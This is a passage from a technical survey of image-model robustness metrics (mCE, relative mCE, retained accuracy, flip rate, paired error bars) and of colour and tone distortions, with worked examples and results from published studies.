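The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the fifteen values, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest distortions from dominating the average, since that error ranged from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise.

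Relative corruption error compares increases over the clean error rates, $e_f^0$ for the classifier and $e_A^0$ for AlexNet:

$$\text{Relative CE}_f(c)=\frac{\big(e_f(c,1)-e_f^0\big)+\dots+\big(e_f(c,5)-e_f^0\big)}{\big(e_A(c,1)-e_A^0\big)+\dots+\big(e_A(c,5)-e_A^0\big)}.$$

Relative mCE is again the average over the fifteen distortions. The brackets show that clean error is subtracted at each of the five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich printed the formula without them, so a reader could think that clean error is subtracted only once, after the summing. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) includes the brackets.

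The original results confirm that the clean error is subtracted at every severity. Under JPEG compression, AlexNet's average error was 60.7%. ResNet-50's corruption error was 77, which means its average error was 77% of AlexNet's, or about 46.7%. The clean errors were 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50. Subtracting these at every severity gives average increases of 17.2 and 22.8 points, and a relative corruption error of about 133, which matches the published 132 within rounding. Subtracting them only once, from the errors summed over all severities, would have given about 81.

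The three imaginary models show how the two scores can disagree. Model C is the reference, and the tint is the only distortion, at a single severity. The errors under the tint are 28% for A, 34% for B and 64% for C. As percentages of C's value, these give corruption errors of 44, 53 and 100. The increases in error are 18, 9 and 14 points, which give relative corruption errors of 129, 64 and 100. Model A is best on corruption error, which here ranks the models by accuracy under distortion, and worst on relative corruption error, which ranks them by the drop in accuracy.

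The networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested date from 2017 or earlier. Lower is better in every column.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 beat AlexNet on mCE but was slightly worse on relative mCE, because it made fewer errors on both clean and distorted photographs but distortion raised its error rate slightly more. Averaged over all fifteen distortions, AlexNet's published error rose from 43.5% on clean photographs to about 79% on distorted ones, an increase of about 35 points. ResNet-50's rose from 23.9% to about 61%, an increase of about 37 points.

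Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. That conclusion fits the drop in accuracy, but the share of clean accuracy retained rose from about 37% for AlexNet to about 51% for ResNet-50. AlexNet also had less accuracy to lose. Under impulse noise, it lost 49 of its 56.5 points on average, so its drop could hardly have been larger.

Their conclusion also applies to only some of the models in their table. DenseNet-121 made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but did better on both mCE and relative mCE, so higher clean accuracy can't explain its improvement under distortion.

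### Retained accuracy under other names

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the fifteen distortions to programs that find objects in a picture and draw a box around each. The usual score for this task is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both finding the objects and avoiding false alarms. They average it over all distortions and severities to get mean performance under corruption (mPC), and then divide by performance on clean images:

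$$\mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

This ratio, relative performance under corruption, is retained accuracy with average precision in place of accuracy. One of their experiments shows the danger of reporting it alone. They trained the same detector on ordinary photographs, on photographs repainted in the styles of various artists, and on both together. These are the results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

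| Training images | Clean | Distorted (mPC) | rPC (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 |
| Repainted | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6 |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9 |

Training on repainted images alone gave the highest ratio but the worst detector on both clean and distorted images. The ratio rose because performance fell by a larger proportion on clean images than on distorted ones. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC and ask developers to report clean performance, mPC and the ratio, which makes such cases easy to spot.

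They also compared detectors with different parts. A stronger backbone, the part of the network that first analyses the image, raised clean performance from 36.3 to 41.3 and distorted performance from 18.2 to 23.4. The drop stayed at about 18 points, while rPC rose from 50.2% to 56.6%. Cascade R-CNN, which instead improves the later stage that locates and labels the objects, scored 40.4 on clean images and 20.1 on distorted ones, so its rPC stayed at about 50% and its drop grew to 20 points.

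When a distortion lowers every model's accuracy by the same number of points, models with high clean accuracy score better on retained accuracy. When every model loses the same share of its accuracy, the drop is smaller for models with low clean accuracy. Both patterns occurred in this one study, so neither score fully separates robustness from clean accuracy. Effective robustness, explained in a later section, instead compares each model with the trend across many models.

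Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025), in *AVROBUSTBENCH*, distort the picture and the sound of videos together and report a score called relative robustness. It is retained accuracy again, as a line of algebra shows:

$$1-\frac{a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{dist}}}{a_{\text{clean}}}=\frac{a_{\text{dist}}}{a_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The ratio of distorted to clean accuracy is described as lying between 0 and 1, but it exceeds 1 whenever a distortion raises accuracy. A detector tested by Michaelis and colleagues similarly scored 27.7 on street scenes in clear weather and 28.0 in rain, which gives a relative performance under corruption (rPC) of 101.1%.

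### Comparing predictions with one another

All the scores so far compare answers with the correct labels. The flip rate compares a classifier's answers with one another. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it for their sequences of slightly changing images, called ImageNet-P. Each sequence has more than 30 frames, and there are ten kinds of change, including brightness, rotation and noise. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, where $x_j^{(i)}$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$, the flip probability is

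$$\mathrm{FP}^{f}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j^{(i)})\neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big].$$

The flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier's answer changes. For noise, where successive frames don't build on one another, each frame is compared with the clean first frame. The flip rate is a classifier's flip probability as a percentage of AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten kinds of change. AlexNet's answer changed at 4.9% of the brightness steps. ResNet-50's flip rate for brightness was 62%, which means its answer changed at about 3.0% of the steps. ResNet-50's mean flip rate was 58.0%.

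Stable answers can still be wrong, since a program that always answers "dog" has a flip rate of zero. In these experiments, VGG-19 had a lower mean flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9 against 72.8) but a higher mCE (88.9 against 84.7). The flip rate is still useful for video systems because it measures how often labels flicker, which mCE doesn't capture.

The same comparison works between a clean input and its distorted copy, and it can reveal changes that cancel out in the drop. Suppose the test set for model A contains 1,000 photographs, with these results:

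| | Right when tinted | Wrong when tinted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right when clean | 700 | 200 |
| Wrong when clean | 20 | 80 |

The tint lowered accuracy by 18 points, but it changed at least 220 answers, or 22%. It may have changed up to 80 more, since a model can go from one wrong answer to another. Of the 900 answers that were right on the clean images, 700, or 78%, stayed right. Retained accuracy is slightly higher, at 80%, because it also counts the 20 answers that became right under the tint.

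### What an average hides

An average over many distortions can hide one severe failure. Saxena and colleagues tested each model in 133 settings, made from 49 distortions at up to three strengths each. On MMBench, a test that depends heavily on the pictures, Qwen3-VL-30B lost less than 2 points on average from a clean accuracy of 90.7%, but it lost 29.4 points in its worst setting. The largest drops in the study came from resampling or warping the image. If a company's software resizes pictures in that way, the average is a poor guide to how the model will do on them.

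Saxena and colleagues therefore report two further scores. The worst-case drop is the largest drop in any setting. The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which the drop exceeds a tenth of clean accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-30B, this rate was 3.8%, or five of the 133 settings.

Opposite changes in accuracy can also cancel out in an average. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for CLIP, a network that matches images with text, with and without TDA, a method that adjusts CLIP's answers during the test. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 25.7% without TDA and 25.8% with it. But TDA lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise from 13.0% to 9.6% and raised accuracy under pixelation from 33.0% to 38.8%, so it is worth considering for low-resolution pictures but not for pictures from a noisy camera.

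Changing the reference model can reverse a ranking based on scores such as mCE, even though any reference model puts the distortions on a common scale and Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any would do. Suppose model P has an error of 20% under tint and 60% under blur, and model Q has 30% and 48%. With a reference model whose errors are 40% and 80%, P scores 62.5 and Q scores 67.5, so P is better, since lower scores are better. With a reference model whose errors are 80% and 60%, P still scores 62.5 but Q scores 58.8, so Q is better.

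Dividing by the reference model's error gives more weight to distortions on which that model makes fewer errors. With AlexNet as the reference, one extra point of error under brightness raises mCE 1.6 times as much as one under impulse noise. It raises relative mCE nearly four times as much, because brightness increased AlexNet's error by only 13 points and impulse noise increased it by 49.

Researchers also use the name mCE for different calculations:

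- *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) sets the reference error to 100%, which turns mCE into a plain average error, and includes the four extra distortions.
- *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) drops the reference altogether.
- *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of distorted handwritten Tamil characters, divides by the errors of the network VGG16-BN and writes the result as a fraction, so 0.75 there corresponds to 75 elsewhere.

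Two papers that use AlexNet may still prepare the images differently. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, note that researchers have used slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C procedure. They took their own AlexNet errors from another paper. They also report the plain average error beside mCE, which lets readers compare results without knowing the reference.

Unequal strengths cause a similar problem. In the MMBench results of Saxena and colleagues, the strongest darkening lowered the score by 1.6 points on average, while the weakest frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. A benchmark with many tonal changes and few blurs will make the same model look more robust. Measuring strength by the change in pixel values doesn't fix this. Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors tended to retain slightly more performance under distortions that changed the pixels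 more. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole picture but preserve local structure, whereas impulse noise alters few pixels but greatly reduces performance. The human-based scales described in the previous section are a better way to match strengths.

Average accuracy also depends on which severity levels are included. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out ImageNet-C's severity 5 because it often obscures the object. A model with accuracies of 70, 60, 50, 30 and 10% at the five levels averages 44% over all five and 52.5% over the first four, so the two averages aren't comparable.

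A model that scores near chance on clean data can look robust because it has little accuracy to lose. If its accuracy falls from 14% to 12% on ten classes, it drops only 2 points and retains 86% of its accuracy, but it loses half of its 4-point advantage over guessing. Maharana and colleagues report a second score, absolute robustness, which is 1 minus the drop divided by 100. On one of their sound and video datasets, the model Wav2CLIP fell from 3.14 to 1.74 on a precision scale that runs to 100. Its absolute robustness was 0.98, the highest of the five models on that dataset, although its precision was the lowest. Its relative robustness was 0.55. Printing the clean and distorted scores side by side would have made it obvious that Wav2CLIP had little precision to lose.

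### Uncertainty in paired comparisons

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would give slightly different scores. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* how to calculate the uncertainty in the difference between two language models' scores on the same questions. The method also works for comparing one classifier's scores on clean and distorted versions of the same items.

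Give each photograph a difference $d_i$, which is 1 if the distortion turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 otherwise. The average $\bar d$ is the accuracy drop, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar d)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

For model A's 1,000 photographs, 200 differences are 1, 20 are −1 and the rest are 0. The average squared difference is 0.22. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.18² or about 0.032, leaves a variance of 0.188, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.188/1000}$, or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the drop, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way, is 18 points plus or minus 2.7.

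Treating the clean and tinted results as separate samples would give a margin of 3.3 points. The paired margin is smaller because photographs that are hard when clean tend to be hard when tinted, and the pairing removes this shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired analysis generally for this reason, since it adds precision at no cost. A reader who has only the two standard errors and the correlation $\rho$ between clean and distorted results can use an equivalent formula from Miller:

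$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar d)=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clean}}^2+\mathrm{SE}_{\text{dist}}^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clean}}\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{dist}}}.$$

Retained accuracy is a ratio, so it needs a slightly different calculation. Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be 1 if the answer is right on the clean and distorted versions of item $i$, and 0 if it is wrong. If $r$ is retained accuracy, a standard approximation is

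$$\mathrm{SE}(r)\approx\frac{1}{a_{\text{clean}}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v_i-r\,u_i)}{N}}.$$

For model A this gives 1.5 points, so its retained accuracy is 80%, plus or minus 2.9 points. The bootstrap is easier to use for mCE. It draws photographs at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times to measure how much the score varies. Each draw must include the photograph's clean version and all its distorted versions to preserve the pairing.

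McNemar's test checks whether a drop could be due to chance alone. It uses only the items whose outcome changed. If $n_-$ answers went from right to wrong and $n_+$ from wrong to right, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|n_--n_+|-1)^2}{n_-+n_+},$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains why this test suits paired results better than a test that compares two separate proportions. Model A's value is about 146, far beyond chance. With fewer than 25 changed outcomes, *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) switches to an exact calculation, the same one that gives the odds for a run of coin tosses. If accuracy on 100 photographs falls from 90% to 84%, with nine answers lost and three gained, the exact probability of a split at least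 this uneven is 0.15. A six-point drop on so small a test set is weak evidence.

To compare two models' drops, an experimenter subtracts one model's $d_i$ from the other's for each photograph and applies the same standard error formula to the differences. If only the separate standard errors are available, the square root of the sum of their squares roughly estimates the standard error of the difference. Suppose model B lost 130 answers and gained 40 on 1,000 photographs. The standard error of its drop is 1.3 points, and the difference between the two drops is 9 points, give or take 3.7, so model B's smaller drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

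Distorting the same items many times adds fewer independent observations than distorted copies. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines 849 questions with 19 distortions at five severities, for a total of 80,655 distorted pairs. If accuracy is 50%, treating all the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.2 points, while 849 independent questions would give 1.7. The right value lies between these, depending on how similar the results for each question are. Averaging the 95 differences for each question and then using the formula with $N=849$ gives the right standard error. In Miller's examples from language tests with related questions, ignoring the grouping made standard errors up to three times too small.

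Worst-case scores need extra caution because the largest of many uncertain drops tends to be an overestimate. Suppose a distortion does no harm on average but switches 10% of the outcomes on a 532-question test, with right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right switches equally likely. The measured drop then has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the largest drop among 133 independent settings would typically be about 3.5 points. Saxena and colleagues report worst-case drops of 5.6 points for two models on a test of that size. Part of this could be chance, but chance could not explain the 29-point drop on MMBench.

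None of these calculations accounts for differences between training runs. *uTHCD-C* does, by training each network five times on different parts of the data. MnasNet had an mCE of 1.85 with a standard deviation of 0.33, even though its clean accuracy was above 97%. EfficientNet scored 0.91 and GoogLeNet 0.98, each with a standard deviation of 0.16, so their order could easily change if they were trained again.

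## Colour and tone changes in images

Colour and tone changes recompute each pixel from its old value, and sometimes from statistics of the whole picture. The pixel's position does not affect the result, so every object keeps its place. The examples below use a dull brown pixel with red, green and blue values of (120, 100, 80). In the formulas, $\mathrm{clip}(v)$ replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 255 with 255.

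### Tints and clipping

A colour tint multiplies each channel $k$ by its own gain $g_k$:

$$x'_k=\mathrm{clip}(g_k\,x_k).$$

With gains of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.7, the brown pixel becomes (144, 100, 56), which is more orange. As long as no value reaches the maximum, each channel's mean and standard deviation scale by the same factor, so the channel's contrast relative to its mean stays the same. But the balance between channels changes. In this pixel, red goes from 1.5 times as strong as blue to about 2.6 times.

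Most ImageNet networks receive normalised values. The software subtracts a fixed mean from each channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation, both computed from the training photographs. For blue, these are 103.5 and 57.4. If a photograph's blue channel has exactly this mean and standard deviation, a gain of 0.7 lowers its mean to 72.45. The fall of 31.05 is about 0.54 standard deviations. For a single pixel whose normalised blue value was $z$, the network now receives

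$$z'=\frac{0.7x-103.5}{57.4}\approx 0.7z-0.54.$$

The normalisation doesn't remove the tint because it uses the training set's mean and not the photograph's own.

Anyone who knows the gain can undo it by dividing, since 144/1.2 is 120, but dividing doesn't restore values that were clipped. A red value of 230 would reach 276, so the computer stores 255, and dividing 255 by 1.2 gives 212.5 instead of 230. Every red value from 213 to 255 ends up as 255, so the original can't be recovered from the stored value. In a photograph of a pink cloud, the faint red shading inside the cloud would disappear.

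Rounding also loses a little information. A gain of 0.7 turns both 81 and 82 into 57, so the restored value can be off by one level, which hardly matters. Colorist, the method in *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (2026), gives each channel of a medical image a chosen mean and standard deviation, which cancels any gain that didn't cause clipping, even if the gain is unknown.

Clipping can also be a distortion in its own right, with limits $a$ and $b$ that the experimenter chooses:

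$$x'=\min(\max(x,a),b).$$

Clipping leaves values between the limits unchanged and turns the rest into flat areas of black, white or full colour. It lowers the standard deviation and moves the mean away from the end where more is cut off.

### White-balance errors

Light from a household bulb is more orange than daylight. A camera corrects for this by multiplying the red, green and blue readings from its sensor by gains that make white paper look white. If the camera uses the gains for the wrong kind of light, the whole photograph takes on a colour cast.

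This sounds like a tint, but the camera goes on to change the picture further before saving it. It applies tone curves and adjusts hue and saturation. Let $r$ be a pixel's sensor reading, $D$ the set of gains and $F$ the later steps. The correct and incorrect pictures are then

$$x_{\text{right}}=F(D_{\text{right}}\,r),\qquad x_{\text{wrong}}=F(D_{\text{wrong}}\,r).$$

If $F$ only raised each channel value $v$ to a power $p$, an error of a factor $g$ in one channel's gain would multiply that channel by $g^p$ in the finished picture, because $(gv)^p=g^pv^p$, and dividing by $g^p$ would remove it. Real cameras also mix the channels and treat bright and dark tones differently, so the error at each pixel depends on that pixel's colour.

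Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, imitated such errors in finished photographs with the formula

$$x_{\text{wrong}}\approx M\,(R,\,G,\,B,\,RG,\,RB,\,GB,\,R^2,\,G^2,\,B^2)^{\top},$$

where $M$ is a table of 3 by 9 numbers. A tint is the special case in which $M$ contains only the three gains. They fitted these tables to 1,797 photographs that had both a correct version and ten other renderings, made with five colour temperatures from 2,850 to 7,500 kelvin and two camera styles. Colour temperature is a scale for the colour of light, from orange to blue. For a new photograph, their program finds the 25 fitted photographs with the most similar colours and averages their tables, giving more weight to closer matches. The result changes the means, the spreads and the relations between channels, and leaves the layout alone.

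### Hue and saturation

To shift hue or saturation, software first converts each pixel to three other numbers. Value is the largest of red, green and blue. Saturation is the gap between the largest and smallest divided by the largest, so it is 0 for grey. Hue is the position on the colour wheel. The brown pixel has a value of 120, a saturation of one third and a hue of 30 degrees, which is orange. With hue and saturation both on a scale from 0 to 1, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, write the shift as

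$$H'=(H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad S'=\min(\max(S+\delta_S,0),1),\qquad V'=V.$$

Rotating the hue by half a turn changes the brown pixel to (80, 100, 120), a dull blue. Adding 0.5 to the original pixel's saturation gives (120, 70, 20), and setting it to 0 gives (120, 120, 120). Reversing the rotation restores the hue apart from rounding. A saturation that has reached 0 or 1 can't be recovered, for the same reason that a clipped red value can't.

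Both shifts preserve value but not perceived brightness. Rotating the hue by half a turn changes pure yellow, (255, 255, 0), to pure blue, (0, 0, 255), while the value stays at 255. A common greyscale formula, $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$, gives 226 for the yellow and 29 for the blue. In greyscale, a yellow flower on a white wall is faint, but after the hue shift it becomes a dark shape. A classifier that ignored colour could therefore still change its answer when the hue changes.

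### Brightness, contrast, gamma and histogram equalisation

The table gives formulas for four tone changes, with results clipped where necessary. In the contrast formula, $m$ is the image's mean, taken here as 110.

| Change | Formula | Brown pixel becomes | What moves | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, $b=40$ | $x+b$ | (160, 140, 120) | Mean | Standard deviation, differences between pixels |
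| Contrast, $a=0.5$ | $m+a(x-m)$ | (115, 105, 95) | Standard deviation, differences between pixels | Mean |
| Gamma, $\gamma=2$ | $255\,(x/255)^{\gamma}$ | (56, 39, 25) | Mean, standard deviation, histogram | Black, white, order of values |
| Histogram equalisation | $255\,F(x)$ | Depends on the picture | Mean, standard deviation, histogram | Order of values |

These changes also affect colour when software applies them to red, green and blue separately. The brown pixel's saturation falls from 0.33 to 0.25 with the added brightness and to 0.17 with the reduced contrast, but rises to about 0.55 with the gamma change. To change tone alone, an experimenter has to separate brightness from colour first.

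A gamma change scales each pixel value to between 0 and 1 and raises it to the power $\gamma$, which shifts the tones between black and white but leaves both ends fixed. An exponent above 1 darkens the middle tones and one below 1 lightens them, though some programs define gamma the other way round. Raising the result to the power $1/\gamma$ undoes the change except in the shadows, where rounding loses detail. With a gamma of 2, for example, every 8-bit value from 0 to 11 rounds to 0.

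Histogram equalisation replaces each pixel value $x$ with $255F(x)$, rounded to a whole number, where $F(x)$ is the share of the picture's pixels with a value of $x$ or less. If 90% of a dark picture's pixels have a value of at most 80, the value 80 becomes 230. The new values spread almost evenly over the whole scale, with a mean near 128 and a standard deviation near 74, whatever the picture looked like before. Undoing the change requires the original histogram.

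Because $F$ depends only on the order of the values, equalisation also erases earlier changes that preserved the order. A greyscale photograph and a copy darkened with gamma are the same after equalisation, apart from rounding. Equalising the three colour channels separately removes a tint in the same way, but it also removes natural differences between the channels, such as the strong green of a forest.

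### Colour experiments from 2018 to 2021

ImageNet-C contains no tints, hue shifts or white-balance errors, so researchers who wanted to study them had to make their own test images.

Hosseini and Poovendran reported the largest drop. Their VGG16 network labelled 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 5.7% after colour shifts. The second figure is close to a worst-case score, because their program tried up to 1,000 random shifts on each image and stopped as soon as the network's answer changed. The first shift tried on each image was an ordinary distortion, since it changed the hue by a random amount and left the saturation alone. It changed the network's answer for just over 14% of the images. One random hue shift therefore lowered accuracy by at most about 14 points, compared with 88 points after the full search.

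The search worked equally well on a network trained to resist small adversarial patterns, reducing its accuracy from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training a VGG16 on colour-shifted images helped much more, with accuracy of 89.9% on clean images and 69.1% after the same search.

Afifi and Brown tested white-balance changes without searching for the most harmful ones. They made ten versions of each of 49,101 ImageNet photographs and tested six networks designed between 2012 and 2015. Accuracy fell by 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points. AlexNet and ResNet-50 lost almost the same amount, although ResNet-50 is far more accurate on clean photographs. These averages understate the effect of a strong colour cast, because one of the five colour temperatures usually looks close to correct. If that one did no harm, the other four would have lowered accuracy by about 14 points on average.

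For smaller datasets, Afifi and Brown give both clean and distorted accuracy:

| Network and test images | Clean | Changed white balance | Retained accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SmallNet, CIFAR-10 | 79.9% | 65.5% | 82% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 79.7% | 85% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.8% | 52.6% | 68% |

The same network lost 24 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but only 14 on CIFAR-10, which has ten. This may be because a colour change is more likely to make the network confuse classes that differ only slightly.

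Afifi and Brown's formula only imitates a camera, so they also took 518 raw photographs and processed them with software that reproduces a camera's real processing steps. On these pictures, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 79.2% with automatic white balance to 73.4% with other white-balance settings, and SmallNet's fell from 46.7% to 40.4%. The drops were less than half as large as on CIFAR-10, but the photographs were also different and harder to classify, so the comparison can't show whether the formula exaggerates the loss of accuracy. The test does confirm that real white-balance errors cause classification mistakes.

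Training on accurate imitations of white-balance errors worked only slightly better than training on simple random shifts of the red, green and blue channels. AlexNet scored 78.8% on images with real white-balance errors after training on the imitations, and 77.9% after training on the random shifts.

De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, used harsher changes. They also started with 49,101 ImageNet photographs, and set whole channels to zero. The table shows percent accuracy for four of their networks. "Noisy student" is a training method that uses extra unlabelled images.

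| Network | Clean | No red | No green | No blue | Blue only | Hue set to 0 | Saturation set to 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 56.7 | 12.8 | 4.2 | 23.3 | 0.9 | 35.6 | 32.6 |
| ResNet | 78.3 | 60.6 | 48.6 | 67.0 | 18.6 | 67.6 | 67.4 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8 | 79.8 | 76.1 | 81.9 | 61.6 | 79.9 | 79.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7, noisy student | 86.8 | 82.7 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 63.2 | 82.3 | 80.9 |

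Removing a channel multiplies its values by zero, which division cannot undo. After normalisation, a missing blue channel reaches the network as a constant −1.8, far below the values it normally receives. Removing green did more damage than removing red or blue. Green contributes most to brightness, so removing it also made the pictures much darker. When only blue remained, the networks often predicted underwater classes such as jellyfish, or night scenes. When De and Pedersen set every hue to 0, which is red, the wrong predictions included pomegranate, red wine and meat market.

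Milder changes had much smaller effects. Reducing each picture to 64 colours lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 1.8 points, and limiting pictures to the colours a newspaper can print lowered it by 6.7 points.

De and Pedersen conclude that larger networks cope better with colour changes. This is generally true, but there are big exceptions. EfficientNet-B6 scored 84.0% on clean photographs but 36.6% on blue-only ones, where the smaller B5 scored 54.8%. Networks of the same family with nearly the same clean accuracy can also differ greatly on extreme colours. EfficientNet-B7 scored less than a point higher than B6 on clean photographs but 25 points higher on blue-only ones.

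### Results from 2025 and 2026

Networks trained today on ImageNet alone still depend on colour. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34, a design from 2015, and its accuracy fell from 73.9% on the ImageNet photographs to 62.4% on greyscale copies. The ResNet in De and Pedersen's table lost about as much when they set saturation to 0. With a longer and more modern training procedure, the ResNet-34 reached 75.9% on clean photographs and averaged 64.0% over hue rotations from 36 to 324 degrees. Accuracy varied with the angle of rotation, and the first version of the network did much worse at some angles than at others.

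Kihara and colleagues also trained the same design with guidance from a second network, which had learned from event-camera data. Event cameras record only changes in brightness, so the data contain no colour. The table compares the two kinds of training.

| Training of ResNet-34 | Clean | Distorted | Accuracy drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, greyscale test | 73.9% | 62.4% | 11.5 |
| With event-camera guidance, greyscale test | 69.7% | 64.6% | 5.1 |
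| Ordinary, longer training, hue test | 75.9% | 64.0% | 12.0 |
| With event-camera guidance, longer training, hue test | 70.8% | 65.8% | 5.0 |

The guided networks scored about two points higher than the colour-dependent network on the distorted photographs, but four to five points lower on the clean ones. Both kinds of network had the same design, so the way a network learns can halve its drop under colour changes. The colour-dependent network is still the better choice for ordinary photographs.

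Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words. In *ColorBench* (2025), Liang, Li and colleagues tested 32 of them, most from 2024 and early 2025, on 493 pictures with questions whose answers don't depend on colour. The researchers made nine recoloured versions of each picture by shifting the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole image, in the part the question was about, or in the largest unrelated part. People removed changes that looked unnatural or made no visible difference.

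A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers correctly on the original and all nine versions. InternVL2.5-78B scored 86.2%, Gemini 2 Flash 70.7% and GPT-4o 46.2%. The smallest model, LLaVA-OV-0.5B, scored 38.7%, and larger models generally did better.

These scores don't measure accuracy under distortion, and Liang and colleagues don't list clean accuracy beside them. Still, the best model, InternVL2.5-78B, must have been right at least 86.2% of the time on every version, so no recolouring can have lowered its accuracy by more than 13.8 points. Low scores are harder to interpret, because a model that was right on 92.6% of the pictures in each version, with mistakes unrelated from one version to the next, would get all ten versions right only 46% of the time, even though colour had no effect on its accuracy. GPT-4o's score also rose to 69.9% when the researchers had it reason step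 by step about the same pictures, so some of its failures came from how it used the picture to reach an answer.

A test on fruit and vegetables shows a larger drop, but the change is less controlled. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP recognised 81.0% of ordinary pictures in 37 fruit and vegetable classes, and 51.3% of pictures with unusual colours. The researchers found the unusual pictures by searching the web for phrases such as "purple lemon". Such pictures may show drawings or toys, so shape and texture can differ too. The paper's own method, which adds visual descriptions to the class names, raised the scores to 85.6% and 55.1% but left the gap at about 30 points.

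Changes in tone seem to do less harm than changes in colour, at least to current vision-language models. Even strong darkening had little effect in the experiments by Saxena and colleagues described earlier. Gamma correction does matter, however, for classifiers designed to rely on colour statistics. *Chroma Clues* (2026), for example, uses such statistics to detect AI-generated images, and gamma correction was among the changes that damaged that evidence most.

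Some tasks depend on colour, so a model should not learn to ignore it. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) studies robots that pick up an object of the right colour under changing light. Its training method varies brightness, contrast, saturation and sharpness widely but never changes hue. A robot model trained this way succeeded in 88.8% of trials under a hostile spotlight, compared with 45.0% for a model trained with narrow variations. In normal light, neither model picked up an object of the wrong colour.

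### Why satellite images gave a different result

Willbo, Pirinen and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of Color and Texture Distortions on Earth Observation Data*, found that colour changes had little effect on three networks that map land cover. These segmentation networks label every pixel of an aerial or satellite image with one of eight classes, such as trees or bare ground. Segmentation is usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct regions divided by the total area they cover. The dataset, OpenEarthMap, has 5,000 images from 44 countries.

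The researchers removed colour from one class at a time. For a pixel $(i,j)$ in the chosen class, with $G$ the greyscale version of image $I$, the new value is

$$I'(i,j)=(1-\lambda)\,I(i,j)+\lambda\,G(i,j).$$

A $\lambda$ of 0 changes nothing, and a $\lambda$ of 1 makes the region fully grey. Pixels outside the region keep their colours. Even at full strength, performance barely fell on most classes, though it fell more on rangeland. The one transformer among the three networks was the most sensitive. Copying the red, green or blue channel into the other two had similarly small effects. Shuffling the pixels within a region, which destroys its texture but keeps its colours, reduced performance much more. None of the networks had been trained with colour changes.

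The difference from ImageNet may come from how the researchers applied the distortion. They distorted only the region of the chosen class, so a grey forest still lay between green fields and a blue river, and the networks used such surroundings. When Willbo and colleagues replaced everything outside the region with a uniform colour, performance fell sharply, even when the region itself was intact. The distortion also follows the region's correct outline exactly, so it can add a visible boundary where the network should draw one. A tint over a whole photograph leaves no part with its normal colours and adds no such boundary.

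The data also differ. Fields and trees change colour with the season, the weather and the sensor, so a network trained on images from many regions can't rely on one shade of green. Afifi and Brown point out that photographs on the web are more uniform in colour because people tend to discard pictures with strong colour casts. The satellite networks also had to separate only eight broad classes, while ImageNet has 1,000, many of which differ mainly in their markings.

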